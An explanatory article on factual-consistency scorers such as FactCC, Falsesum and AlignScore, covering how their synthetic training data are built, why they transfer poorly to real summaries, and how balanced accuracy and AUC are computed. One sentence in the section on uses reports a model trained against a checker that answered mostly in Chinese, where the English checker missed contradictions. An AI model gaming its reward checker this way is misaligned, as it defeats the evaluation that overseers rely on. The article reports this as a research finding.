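# Synthetic Training Data for Factual-Consistency Scorers and How Well the Scorers Transfer to Real Text

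## What a factual-consistency scorer does and how its training labels are made

A factual-consistency scorer is a model that reads a source text and a claim and returns a number for how well the source supports the claim. The source, or *context*, may be a news article, a meeting transcript or a passage that a search engine retrieved. The claim is usually a sentence that a language model wrote based on the source. Much of the early work dealt with automatic summaries, which tend to read fluently even when the article doesn't support them. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) cites studies that found inconsistencies in up to 30% of model-written summaries.

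Take this context:

> The Mill Lane library reopened on 4 May after builders spent nine months repairing its roof. The town council paid £2.1 million for the work.

The context supports the claim "The roof repair took nine months" and contradicts "The library reopened in March". The claim "The library reopened on 4 May with a new children's room" is harder to judge because the context confirms the date but neither mentions the children's room nor rules it out. One such addition makes the whole claim *unsupported*. Many scorers put contradictions in the same class. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small scorers, does so because outright contradictions are rare in its test data.

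Support is different from truth. If the newspaper misprinted the bill and the council really paid £3.1 million, the claim that the work cost £2.1 million is false, but the context still supports it. The claim about the library's new children's room may also be true, even though the context doesn't support it. *TRUE* (2022), a study that converted eleven human-labelled datasets to one format, deliberately judges claims only against the context, because judgements of real-world truth vary with what the judge knows and believes, while everyone can look at the same context. A scorer that follows this definition therefore doesn't protect against errors in the source.

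### The descent from natural language inference

The task comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads two short texts and decides whether the second follows from the first. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined an influential version for a 2005 competition, which they describe in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). In their definition, a text entails a hypothesis if people with ordinary background knowledge would typically infer the hypothesis from it. Annotators were told to mark a hypothesis false if it had any part that the text did not establish, but the inference did not have to be certain. One text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the annotators accepted that the cardinal died in 1993, although a wounded man could in theory have lived into 1994. NIST's *7th Textual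 Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) keeps this allowance in what it gives as the standard definition, that a human reader would infer the hypothesis to be "most likely true".

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a dataset large enough to train neural networks on the task. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples of animals being outdoors, puppies chasing a stick and pets sitting on a couch. The dataset has 570,152 sentence pairs with the labels *entailment*, *neutral* and *contradiction*, which correspond to the three library claims above.

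Researchers have therefore often used NLI models as ready-made scorers, but the texts in the two tasks are very different. The captions average 14 words and the sentences written for them average 8. The documents in one of the test sets that *MiniCheck* gathered average more than 1,800 words, and the evidence for a claim may be in several places.

### What people use scorers for

Some scorers check answers in running systems. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for adding controls to chatbots, offers the scorer from *AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which compares a chatbot's answer with the knowledge base it should rest on. NVIDIA's documentation page *AlignScore Integration* lists an average delay of about 45 milliseconds when the model is loaded in memory and 220 milliseconds when it runs as a separate service. The check covers only messages for which the developer has switched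 it on.

Researchers also use scorers to compare language models. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025), a MiniCheck model checks long answers, and an answer fails if any statement in it is unsupported.

Using a scorer as a training signal puts the most strain on it. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded a summariser when an NLI model judged that its output followed from the article, and warned that the more consistent summaries may also copy more or say less. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) instead uses several scorers to pick the better of two summaries and trains the summariser to prefer it. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), the reward is the share of an answer's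 sentences that a MiniCheck model scores above a threshold, and a model from a different family, not used in training, judges the result. The separate judge is a sensible precaution because training can reinforce errors that the scorer misses. In one configuration in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), a model trained only on English data gave 64.4% of its answers in Chinese, where an English-language checker was less likely to find a contradiction.

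### Why human labels are scarce

Scorers need a great many labelled claims to learn from, and people label them slowly and inconsistently. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing and found the agreement between annotators too low to rely on. They cite earlier work by Falke and colleagues, who needed twelve annotations per example to reach a kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators always agree. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), which cites the same work, gives a figure of 0.65 for agreement between three crowd annotators and experts. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines and split the judgement into two stages.

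Three of the *MiniCheck* researchers took about 100 seconds to label each pair in a sample. At that pace, reading each of 100,000 training examples twelve times would take roughly 33,000 hours. Much of that time would be spent confirming that sentences are correct, because errors can be rare. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, report errors in only 14% of the summaries in one human-checked sample from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news articles with summaries. Kryściński and colleagues labelled 1,434 sentences themselves and kept them for development and testing. *MiniCheck* describes the existing datasets of real errors as largely test-only because labelling takes so much work.

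### Four ways to make training data

*Recast data* comes from datasets that already carry labels for some other task. Zha and colleagues converted fifteen of them, from seven tasks. For a question-answering dataset, a language model merges each question and answer into one statement, which becomes the claim, and the passage becomes the context. (The 2005 annotators did this by hand, turning "Who is Ariel Sharon?" into the statement that Sharon is Israel's prime minister.) Most of the text is real, apart from the converted wording, but the label's new meaning is artificial because the label was made for a different question. For example, a context fully supports a claim that repeats half of it, but the two are not paraphrases because they don't say the same thing. *TRUE* acknowledges this mismatch in the paraphrase dataset it includes, but keeps the dataset because its non-paraphrases usually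 contradict each other.

*Rule-made errors* come from editing a correct sentence mechanically. Kryściński and colleagues took sentences from news articles and swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or inserted a "not". In one of their examples, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The context and the original sentence are real, but the error is artificial. The program labels each sentence according to the rule it applied, and that label can be wrong. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) notes that an edit may fail to create an error. This would happen if a program replaced a person's name with another name for the same person.

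Gekhman and colleagues used errors that summarisation models really made. They had models of several sizes summarise real articles, then asked a much larger language model whether each summary was consistent with its article. Only these *teacher labels* are artificial. The smaller model trained on them also learns from the teacher's mistakes, which nobody has marked.

*Machine-written pairs* use text generated by a model. In one of the two procedures in *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 takes a claim and writes a document in which each fact in the claim follows only from two sentences combined. It then rewrites the document without one of those sentences, so that the document should no longer support the claim. The label is set by this design, though a further GPT-4 check filters the results. The other procedure starts from human-written documents and has GPT-4 write the claims. In *Hallucination Self-Play*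 (2026), a generator writes hallucinated answers, which are labelled as hallucinated by construction. The faithful examples come from a model told to stick to the documents, and some are still wrong after filtering.

### Three ways for training data to miss the target

*Error shift* means that the mistakes in real text differ in kind or frequency from those in the training data. Goyal and Durrett trained scorers on artificial errors, some made by editing rules and some by a paraphrasing model. On CNN/Daily Mail, these scorers were over 90% accurate on artificial errors held back from training, but only 64% to 77% accurate on summaries that people had labelled. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, their accuracy was 51% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. When Goyal and Durrett examined the errors of a strong XSum summariser, 60% introduced material that was not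 in the article, whereas a name swap only rearranges names already there. Training on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries raised the best result to 78.7%, but that scorer was only 55.9% accurate on CNN/Daily Mail. Human labels therefore don't solve the problem if the labelled summaries contain different mistakes. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) found a related gap in a task without any source text. GPT-5.4, the best model on artificial word replacements, did far worse on real errors that newspapers had corrected.

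*Text shift* means that the subject, length or style of the text has changed. Gekhman and colleagues trained a large model on 100,000 rule-made examples from CNN/Daily Mail articles. Its AUC (explained below; 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) was 81.2 on human-labelled summaries of articles from the same collection and 65.1 on summaries of XSum articles. The same model trained on NLI data alone scored 81.1 on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 85.0 on the XSum ones, so the XSum sets were not simply harder. However, the 16-point drop can't be attributed to text shift alone, because XSum summaries differ in the errors they contain as well as in style.

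*Labelling shift* means that the annotators of two datasets followed different rules. Most readers would infer from the context that the Mill Lane library was closed for nine months, and the 2005 guidelines would probably allow the claim. An annotator who accepts only what the text states would reject it, since the library could have shut some weeks before the builders arrived. Goyal and Durrett remark that there is no standard for whether inferences and world knowledge count. The datasets in *TRUE* also differ in how they combine annotators' judgements. In one, a summary is consistent only if all three experts gave it five out of five; in another, the majority of three annotators decides. A scorer trained on one such dataset can lose accuracy on another even if it correctly applies the rules it learned.

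### Thresholds, balanced accuracy and AUC

A score becomes a verdict only when someone chooses a *threshold* above which a claim counts as supported. The usual measure of the verdicts is *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

Plain accuracy would be misleading. In the CNN/Daily Mail test set that *MiniCheck* uses, 10% of the claims are unsupported, so a scorer that accepts every claim has 90% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy, the same as chance.

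*AUC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, and papers often report it multiplied by 100. The invented scores below show how much the two measures can differ.

| | Four supported claims | Four unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar dataset | 0.96, 0.88, 0.74, 0.58 | 0.63, 0.35, 0.21, 0.08 |
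| New dataset | 0.97, 0.92, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.80, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55 |

Each row contains 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one supported and one unsupported claim. On the familiar dataset, the supported claim scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.58 and the unsupported claim scores 0.63. The AUC is therefore 15/16, or about 94%. The new dataset has the same AUC, because the supported claim again scores lower in only one pair, 0.71 against 0.80.

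With a threshold of 0.5, the scorer accepts all four supported claims in the familiar dataset and catches three of the four unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of (100% + 75%) / 2 = 87.5%. In the new dataset, every claim scores above 0.5, so the scorer accepts all eight and its balanced accuracy is 50%. It still ranks the claims as well as before, and a threshold of 0.7 would restore the balanced accuracy to 87.5%.

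*MiniCheck* reports how SummaC-CV, an older scorer built on NLI, performed on claims from language models' answers to search queries. Its balanced accuracy was 53.4% with the threshold at the midpoint of the score range, and 74.3% with a threshold tuned on other claims from the same dataset. The tuning could draw on 1,537 human-labelled claims, and developers who apply a scorer to a new kind of document seldom have nearly that many. *MiniCheck* therefore reports its main results at the fixed midpoint. *TRUE* relies chiefly on AUC, which measures how well a scorer separates consistent claims from inconsistent ones, but not whether anyone could find the right threshold without labels.

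## FactCC: errors made by editing rules

FactCC is a scorer trained entirely on examples generated by editing rules. Kryściński and colleagues built it in 2019, when summarisers mostly reworded single sentences or short passages from an article. They found that most of these summarisers' mistakes involved a wrong name, number or pronoun. A program can easily make such mistakes, so they wrote a few editing rules and generated 1,003,355 training examples, about half of them unsupported.

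### One sentence through the rules

The program picks a random sentence from a news article as the claim and uses the whole article as the context, so the context supports the unedited claim. Translation software then turns the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English, which gives a reworded claim that the context should still support. To make unsupported claims, the program applies the swaps and negations described in the previous section, taking the replacement names and numbers from the same article.

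Suppose the article about the Mill Lane library also contains the sentence "Helen Marsh said her staff had moved 14,000 books before the repair." The rules could produce these claims:

| Edit | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helen Marsh said her staff had moved 14,000 books before the repair. | Supported |
| Back-translation | Before the repair, Helen Marsh said, her employees had relocated 14,000 books. | Supported |
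| Name swap | Mill Lane said her staff had moved 14,000 books before the repair. | Unsupported |
| Number swap | Helen Marsh said her staff had moved 2.1 million books before the repair. | Unsupported |
| Pronoun swap | Helen Marsh said his staff had moved 14,000 books before the repair. | Unsupported |
| Negation | Helen Marsh said her staff had not moved 14,000 books before the repair. | Unsupported |
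| Noise | Helen Marsh said her her staff had moved 14,000 books before the repair. | Same as before the edit |

The name swap reads strangely because the program picks names at random from a single pool of people, places and institutions. The program also repeats or deletes random words as noise, which Kryściński and colleagues added so that the scorer would tolerate the clumsy wording of real summarisers.

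FactCC is BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, trained to classify the claims. A second version, FactCCX, also highlights the words that seem wrong and the relevant passage of the article. People who saw the highlights checked claims 21% faster, and their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

These methods assume that the unedited text is correct. This is a safe assumption for FactCC because each claim starts as a sentence from the article. Several later projects instead edited *reference summaries* (the human-written summaries that come with the articles), where the assumption can fail badly.

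### Two collections of news summaries

Most of this early work used CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. CNN/Daily Mail pairs English news articles with human-written summaries that are several sentences long and reuse much of the article's wording. Goyal and Durrett consider these summaries generally reliable.

XSum contains 226,711 BBC articles. The summary is the article's journalist-written introductory sentence, and the context is the text below it. Journalists often put facts in that sentence that they don't repeat in the rest of the article. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to mark the unsupported words in 2,500 XSum summaries, made up of the reference summary and four summarisers' outputs for each of 500 articles. In 76.9% of the reference summaries, all three annotators marked at least one word as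 unsupported. For example, one reference summary dates a London mayoral election to 2016, but the article doesn't give the year. A training set that treats XSum reference summaries as supported therefore mislabels most of them.

### Early signs of a gap

Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on 503 sentences from CNN/Daily Mail summaries they had labelled themselves. Its balanced accuracy was 72.65%, while the same base model reached only 51% to 52% after training on NLI or fact-checking data. But on the XSum summaries Maynez and colleagues had annotated, FactCC scored 54.11%, below the NLI-trained model's 59.92%. Kryściński and colleagues found this unsurprising, since people write NLI claims in their own words, whereas the editing rules never condense several sentences into one.

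In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) compared a model's performance on artificial and real errors. They damaged CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries with similar rules and trained the model to restore the originals. If the model changed a summary, they counted the summary as classified unsupported. These classifications were 84.38% accurate on a test set with nearly equal numbers of damaged and undamaged summaries, but their balanced accuracy was 66.46% on the 503 real sentences.

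The model also repaired 62.13% of the artificial errors but only 11 of the 62 real ones (17.74%). The true difference is probably larger, because a repair of an artificial error counted only if it matched the reference summary exactly, while a repair of a real error counted if a human reader found the result consistent with the article.

### What the real errors looked like

Goyal and Durrett compared the artificial errors with the ones that summarisers made. They call an error *intrinsic* if the summary garbles information from the article, and *extrinsic* if it adds information that the article doesn't contain. They also sort errors by the part of the sentence that is wrong. These are examples for the library article:

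| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Entity (names, dates, quantities) | "Helen Lane said the books had moved" | "The Leeds library reopened" |
| Event (who did what) | "Helen Marsh paid for the work" | "The mayor cut a ribbon" |
| Noun phrase (other descriptions) | "The £2.1 million library reopened" | "The Victorian library reopened" |

A leftover category holds ungrammatical, repetitive or wholly garbled text.

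They classified the errors in 100 XSum summaries by BART, one of the best summarisers of the time, and in 50 CNN/Daily Mail summaries from ten older models. Most of BART's errors were extrinsic. In the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, most errors were intrinsic and concerned events, often because the summariser had shortened or merged sentences. One summary said that two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The editing rules produced intrinsic event errors almost exclusively by swapping pronouns, unlike the error in this example.

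The exact proportions are less certain. Goyal and Durrett labelled some of the summaries independently and agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, later combined several annotated datasets and found that about half of the CNN/Daily Mail errors were extrinsic, against about 70% for XSum. They found that the most common errors differed between two datasets of XSum summaries by BART. XSum has the larger share of invented material in both analyses, but annotators clearly apply the categories differently.

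### How scorers transferred

Goyal and Durrett then trained scorers on two types of artificial error. For the first, they took 50,000 of FactCC's CNN/Daily Mail examples and made a similar number from XSum with the same rules. For the second, they used a paraphrasing model to produce a ranked list of rewordings for each reference summary. They took the tenth-best, because lower-ranked rewordings are more likely to change the meaning. They then labelled any new information in it as unsupported. This gave 40,000 examples for each collection.

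They trained three scorers on each set. The first classifies the summary as a whole. The second checks every grammatical link between two words, such as the link between "moved" and "books", and rejects the summary if any link is unsupported. The third also checks links, but was trained on labels for whole summaries.

Overall, accuracy was high on held-back artificial errors and much lower on real ones. The table gives each scorer's balanced accuracy on human-labelled summaries.

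| Training data | Test summaries | Whole summary | Word links | Word links, whole-summary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule edits | CNN/Daily Mail | 72.3 | 76.7 | 75.2 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | CNN/Daily Mail | 64.4 | 72.1 | 71.1 |
| Rule edits | XSum | 50.9 | 51.2 | 53.6 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | XSum | 54.2 | 53.0 | 51.6 |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | XSum | 65.6 | 78.7 | 70.9 |

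The scorers in the two middle XSum rows had trained on edited or paraphrased XSum summaries, so unfamiliar subject matter can't explain why they barely beat guessing. Goyal and Durrett attribute the failure to error shift. Wrong labels on the *supported* training examples could also explain it. The training data treated XSum reference summaries as correct, but Maynez and colleagues' annotators found unsupported words in most of them. The human-labelled data also includes reference summaries, so a scorer that learned its training labels perfectly would have accepted many summaries that the annotators rejected. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and both probably contributed.

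Human labels helped a lot on XSum, although much of the benefit came from knowing which words were wrong. The whole-summary scorer reached 65.6% when trained on the same 2,000 summaries with only one label each. The word-level labels also transferred from one summariser to another. When Goyal and Durrett excluded one summariser's output from the training data, balanced accuracy on that summariser was between 74.1% and 85.3%, about the same as when they included it.

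On CNN/Daily Mail, however, the best of these scorers reached 55.9%, about 20 points below the best result with rule edits, so artificial data can't be the only cause of poor transfer.

### Did strict labels cause the drop?

The two test sets also differ in how people labelled them. Kryściński and colleagues gave each CNN/Daily Mail sentence a single verdict. For XSum, Goyal and Durrett counted a summary as unsupported if any word in it was marked as hallucinated, so "2016" alone is enough to fail an otherwise faithful summary of the mayoral election. Some of the drop in performance between the test sets could therefore come from this difference in labelling.

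The rule follows from the definition of support in the previous section, and it would distort the comparison mainly if many of the marked words were harmless. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) points out that these annotations don't separate true additions from false ones. Maynez and colleagues did have the machine-written summaries checked for truth in a second round, by annotators who could consult Wikipedia and Google. Accepting summaries whose additions were true would have raised the share of acceptable summaries by only 2.6 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the summariser. Maynez and colleagues presumed the reference summaries, a fifth of the 2,500, to be true and left them out of this check.

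How disagreements between annotators are handled may matter more. If a word counts as unsupported only when all three annotators marked it, about 23% of the 2,500 summaries are fully supported. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used the same annotations in its collection of six test sets, but in its version 10.2% are supported, most likely because it required fewer annotators to agree. Tang and colleagues also found 98 summaries that have opposite labels in this dataset and another, FRANK.

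Strict labels can't explain all of the failure on XSum. The NLI-trained model in Kryściński and colleagues' test wasn't trained on these annotations either, yet it scored 59.92%, higher than any scorer trained on artificial data did on XSum.

Labelling and thresholds probably explain more of the failure in the other direction. In Laban and colleagues' versions of the two test sets, 85.0% of the CNN/Daily Mail sentences are supported, compared with only 10.2% of the XSum summaries. A scorer trained on mostly unsupported XSum summaries will tend to reject too many CNN/Daily Mail sentences. Tang and colleagues retested the released word-link scorer, trained on the human-labelled XSum summaries, on the same 503 CNN/Daily Mail sentences. Its balanced accuracy was 70.4%, whereas Goyal and Durrett had reported 55.9%.

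Tang and colleagues chose the threshold using other labelled CNN/Daily Mail sentences, and they averaged the scores of the links instead of rejecting a summary for one bad link. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, but they suggest that the scorer could rank CNN/Daily Mail summaries much better than its original verdicts implied. Still, 70.4% is below the 76.7% that the same type of scorer reached with rule edits. The human labels from XSum transferred to some extent, but only after Tang and colleagues adjusted the scorer with CNN/Daily Mail labels.

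### More realistic errors

Another response was to keep the artificial errors but make them more like real ones. In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write false summaries without showing it any examples. They blanked out parts of a CNN/Daily Mail reference summary and gave the model a shuffled list of phrases from the article and the summary. The model learned to pick the right phrases and restore the original. To generate errors, they removed the right phrases from the list, so the model had to fill the gaps with something else from the article. For example, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges".

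This produces intrinsic errors. To produce extrinsic errors, Utama and colleagues withheld the right phrases during training as well, so that the model learned to invent plausible text.

They trained one scorer on a standard NLI dataset plus 100,000 of these examples, and another on the same dataset plus 100,000 FactCC examples. Both sets of examples come from CNN/Daily Mail articles. The figures below are averages of five training runs. Ranksum measures how often the scorer puts a consistent summary first among several candidates, and the other three figures are balanced accuracy.

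| Test set | With FactCC examples | With Falsesum examples |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC's human-labelled sentences | 73.87 | 83.52 |
| Ranksum | 67.29 | 72.90 |
| QAGS | 73.50 | 75.05 |
| SummEval | 60.04 | 65.18 |
| Average | 69.02 | 74.17 |

A classifier trained on the claims alone could tell FactCC's supported and unsupported claims apart with 82.15% accuracy, because many edited sentences sound wrong, as "Mill Lane said her staff had moved" does. A scorer can thus do well on rule edits without comparing the claim with the article, which helps explain why scorers had learned so little from them. Falsesum's claims were harder to classify without the article, but the same type of classifier still reached 69.38% accuracy, well above chance. The scorer trained with FactCC examples also accepted nearly every summary that copied most of its wording from the article, including the wrong ones.

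Some of Falsesum's labels are wrong. Utama and colleagues read 200 of the summaries labeled false and found that only 86% of the intrinsic ones and 81% of the extrinsic ones were inconsistent with the article. In the other cases, the model had correctly guessed the missing phrase or found an equivalent. The scorer still improved, so realistic errors with some wrong labels were more useful here than crude errors.

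The results provide little evidence about XSum, where the earlier scorers had failed. QAGS is the only one of the four test sets with XSum summaries, which make up about a quarter of it, and Falsesum's advantage was smallest on QAGS. Utama and colleagues also kept the assumption that reference summaries are correct, which is reasonable for CNN/Daily Mail but would cause problems if the same procedure were used on XSum.

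FactCC's examples remained useful in a smaller role. Laban and colleagues introduced SummaC-CV, which uses an existing NLI model to compare each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the article. A small layer with 50 adjustable numbers then combines the resulting scores. They trained only this layer, using 10,000 FactCC examples. It receives only the scores, so it can't learn to recognise awkward wording.

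Tang and colleagues tuned thresholds for each dataset and found that SummaC-CV had a balanced accuracy of 89.1% on the 503 CNN/Daily Mail sentences and about 65% to 68% on Maynez and colleagues' XSum summaries. A version that has no trained layer and keeps only the best match for each sentence scored 83.5% and about 51% to 53%, respectively. The trained layer also uses the full range of NLI scores, so training on the rule-made examples may explain only part of the improvement.

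All 503 of those sentences came from summarisers that were outdated by 2022. Tang and colleagues found that scorers were on average about 10 points less accurate on CNN/Daily Mail summaries from newer models, such as BART, than on summaries from the oldest models, whose mistakes were more obvious.

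## AlignScore: one model trained on 4.7 million recast examples

The scorers in the previous section were trained on a narrow range of errors, mostly in news summaries, and lost accuracy where the real errors were different. Zha and colleagues tried to solve this problem with more varied training data. They converted fifteen existing datasets, built for seven tasks, to one format and trained a single model, AlignScore, on 4.7 million examples. They released versions with 125 million and 355 million parameters. The results below are for the larger version unless stated otherwise.

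Each example is recast as a pair of texts, a context and a claim. The claim is *aligned* with the context, meaning the context supports it, if the context contains all of the claim's information and doesn't contradict it. The trained model, called the *unified alignment function*, takes any such pair and estimates how well the claim aligns with the context.

### Seven tasks in one format

Zha and colleagues used at most 500,000 examples from each dataset. With that limit, the tasks contributed roughly these amounts:

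| Task | Datasets | Examples | The pair and its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI, DocNLI | 1.56 million | Premise and hypothesis, with their original label |
| Paraphrase | QQP, PAWS, WikiText-103 | 1.36 million | Two sentences; aligned if they mean the same |
| Fact verification | FEVER, VitaminC | 580,000 | Evidence and claim, with their original label |
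| Information retrieval | MS MARCO | 500,000 | Passage, and a statement made from a search query and its answer; aligned if the passage answers the query |
| Question answering | SQuAD v2, RACE | 480,000 | Passage, and a statement made from a question and an answer; aligned if the answer is right |
| Summarisation | WikiHow | 160,000 | Article and summary; aligned if the summary is unaltered |
| Semantic similarity | SICK, STS Benchmark | 10,000 | Two sentences, with a similarity score from 0 to 1 |

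For example, the question "When did the sale of Weather Company assets close?" and the answer "January 29, 2016" become the claim "The sale of Weather Company assets closed on January 29, 2016". The passage contains this date, so the pair is aligned.

AlignScore uses wrong answers to turn question-answering data into unsupported claims. RACE is a multiple-choice dataset, so it already includes wrong answers. SQuAD v2 includes questions that the passage can't answer, and a question-answering model generates answers to them anyway. For example, one passage about Tibet mentions political changes in 1723 and 1728, and the question is what a Qing commander did in 1732 and 1728. The model's answer produces the claim that the commander executed rebels' supporters in those years, and this claim gets the label "not aligned".

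The paraphrase data fits the definition least well. Paraphrase differs from support, as described earlier. QQP pairs also consist of questions, such as "How do I lose weight fast?", and a question contains no claim that another text could support.

### Which parts are artificial

Most of the examples are recast, but a model worded the claims that came from questions and search queries, and a model also generated some of the wrong answers.

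Zha and colleagues mark two datasets as containing synthetic examples. The first, WikiText-103, is unlabeled Wikipedia text. They made aligned pairs from it by back-translation, as in FactCC, and unaligned pairs by hiding a random 25% of the words in the second text and having a small language model fill the gaps. For WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, they used the real summaries and added others made of sentences copied from the article. They altered these summaries with the same masking method to get unaligned pairs.

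Some of the other datasets were partly artificial before recasting. Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021) built most of *DocNLI* from news summaries, and CNN/Daily Mail was by far their largest source. They treated the human-written summaries as supported and made unsupported versions by having a model replace eight words, swapping five names or other entities, or having a text generator replace a sentence with a new one. They read 200 of the altered summaries and found that none was still correct, mainly because the edits changed so much. The labels are therefore cleaner than Falsesum's, but the errors are probably cruder than those a summariser makes.

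As with FactCC's data, a classifier that saw only the claims could tell many of the altered summaries from the real ones. To counter this, Yin and colleagues added pairs in which an altered summary is the context and the real summary is the unsupported claim. They also added pairs in which a longer copy of an altered summary supports that summary. Because AlignScore trains on DocNLI, its data includes CNN/Daily Mail articles paired with summaries that have machine-made errors. Its table of datasets lists DocNLI simply as natural language inference.

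### Three outputs and one loss

The datasets' labels differ: SNLI has three (entailment, neutral and contradiction), the question-answering data has two, and the similarity data has a numerical score. Zha and colleagues kept these differences to avoid losing information. Their model is RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, with three small output layers, or *heads*. RoBERTa takes both texts together as input and represents the pair as a list of numbers. One head turns this list into probabilities for three labels, another into probabilities for two, and the last into a similarity score.

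Training minimises the sum of the heads' errors:

L_total = λ₁ L_3way + λ₂ L_binary + λ₃ L_regression, with λ₁ = λ₂ = λ₃ = 1

For the two classification heads, the error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The error is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. For the similarity head, the error is the squared difference between the predicted score and the true one. If the true score is 0.32 and the model predicts 0.60, the error is 0.28², or about 0.08.

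AlignScore uses only the three-way head to score a claim, because this head worked best in tests. About 1.6 million of the examples, from SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI, FEVER and VitaminC, have three-way labels. The other two-thirds, including all the question-answering data, can improve the score only by changing the RoBERTa model that the heads share.

### Chunks, sentences and an average

RoBERTa can read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and many articles are longer. AlignScore therefore splits the context into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, always at the end of a sentence, and splits the claim into sentences. It compares every sentence with every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score and averages the results:

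AlignScore(context, claim) = mean over claim sentences *j* of [ max over chunks *i* of alignment(chunk *i*, sentence *j*) ]

Here, alignment is the probability that the three-way head gives to "aligned". Suppose a longer article about the Mill Lane library fills two chunks and a summary has three sentences. The scores are invented:

| Summary sentence | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
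| The library reopened on 4 May. | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| The roof repair took nine months. | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The library has a new children's room. | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The summary's score is (0.97 + 0.88 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.66. With a threshold of 0.5, the summary would pass even though nothing in the article supports its last sentence. The problem is worse for longer summaries. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the average is 0.86.

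Zha and colleagues chose the average because they wanted graded scores. People often judge consistency by degree, but the model tends to give each pair a score near 0 or 1. The average roughly measures the share of the claim that the context supports. Averaging makes sense for ranking summaries, but it conflicts with the rule that one unsupported detail makes the whole claim unsupported.

Taking the lowest sentence score would follow that rule and give 0.12 in the example. In *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks*, Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared this with averaging, using ALIGN, a successor to AlignScore. On the SummaC benchmark (described below), the lowest score gave an AUC of 89.1 and the average 89.0. On TRUE, the lowest score gave 86.2 and the average 87.2. The researchers suggest that averaging smooths out the model's mistakes. If a model wrongly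 gave a low score to one supported sentence in twenty, and these mistakes were independent, taking the lowest score would reject 40% of fully supported ten-sentence summaries.

Splitting the context causes different errors. Suppose the summary contains the sentence "The library reopened on 4 May after a £2.1 million repair", but the date is in chunk 1 and the cost is in chunk 2. Neither chunk supports the whole sentence, so the scores might be 0.21 and 0.17. AlignScore keeps the higher score, 0.21, and treats a supported sentence as unsupported. Taking the maximum can also make the score too high. If the mayor says in chunk 1 that the work cost £1.8 million and chunk 2 corrects the figure, a sentence repeating the mayor's figure may still score high against chunk 1.

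Splitting the claim into sentences can also lose meaning, since a sentence such as "She paid for it" means little without the one before. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes short claims made of self-contained sentences. Still, in the original experiments, chunks worked better than giving the model the whole article and truncating the end, and better than two methods that matched the claim against the context sentence by sentence.

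### Results on SummaC and TRUE

Most of the tests came from two collections. SummaC, which Laban and colleagues assembled, contains six human-labelled sets of summaries. TRUE contains eleven datasets: five of news summaries, three of dialogue replies, two of fact verification and one of paraphrases.

AlignScore's average AUC was 88.6 on SummaC, where the next-best scorer had 84.6, and 87.4 on TRUE, where the next best had 82.5. It had trained on examples from three of TRUE's datasets (PAWS, FEVER and VitaminC). Its average on TRUE's other datasets was 83.8, compared with 79.4 for the next best. Scorers trained on artificial errors had barely beaten guessing on Maynez and colleagues' XSum summaries. On those summaries, as labelled in SummaC, AlignScore's AUC was 75.8, compared with 55.1 for FactCC.

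Zha and colleagues also compared AlignScore with G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4 to rate summaries. AlignScore's scores matched human ratings more closely on two of the three datasets, though the GPT-4 of early 2023 is now a weak baseline.

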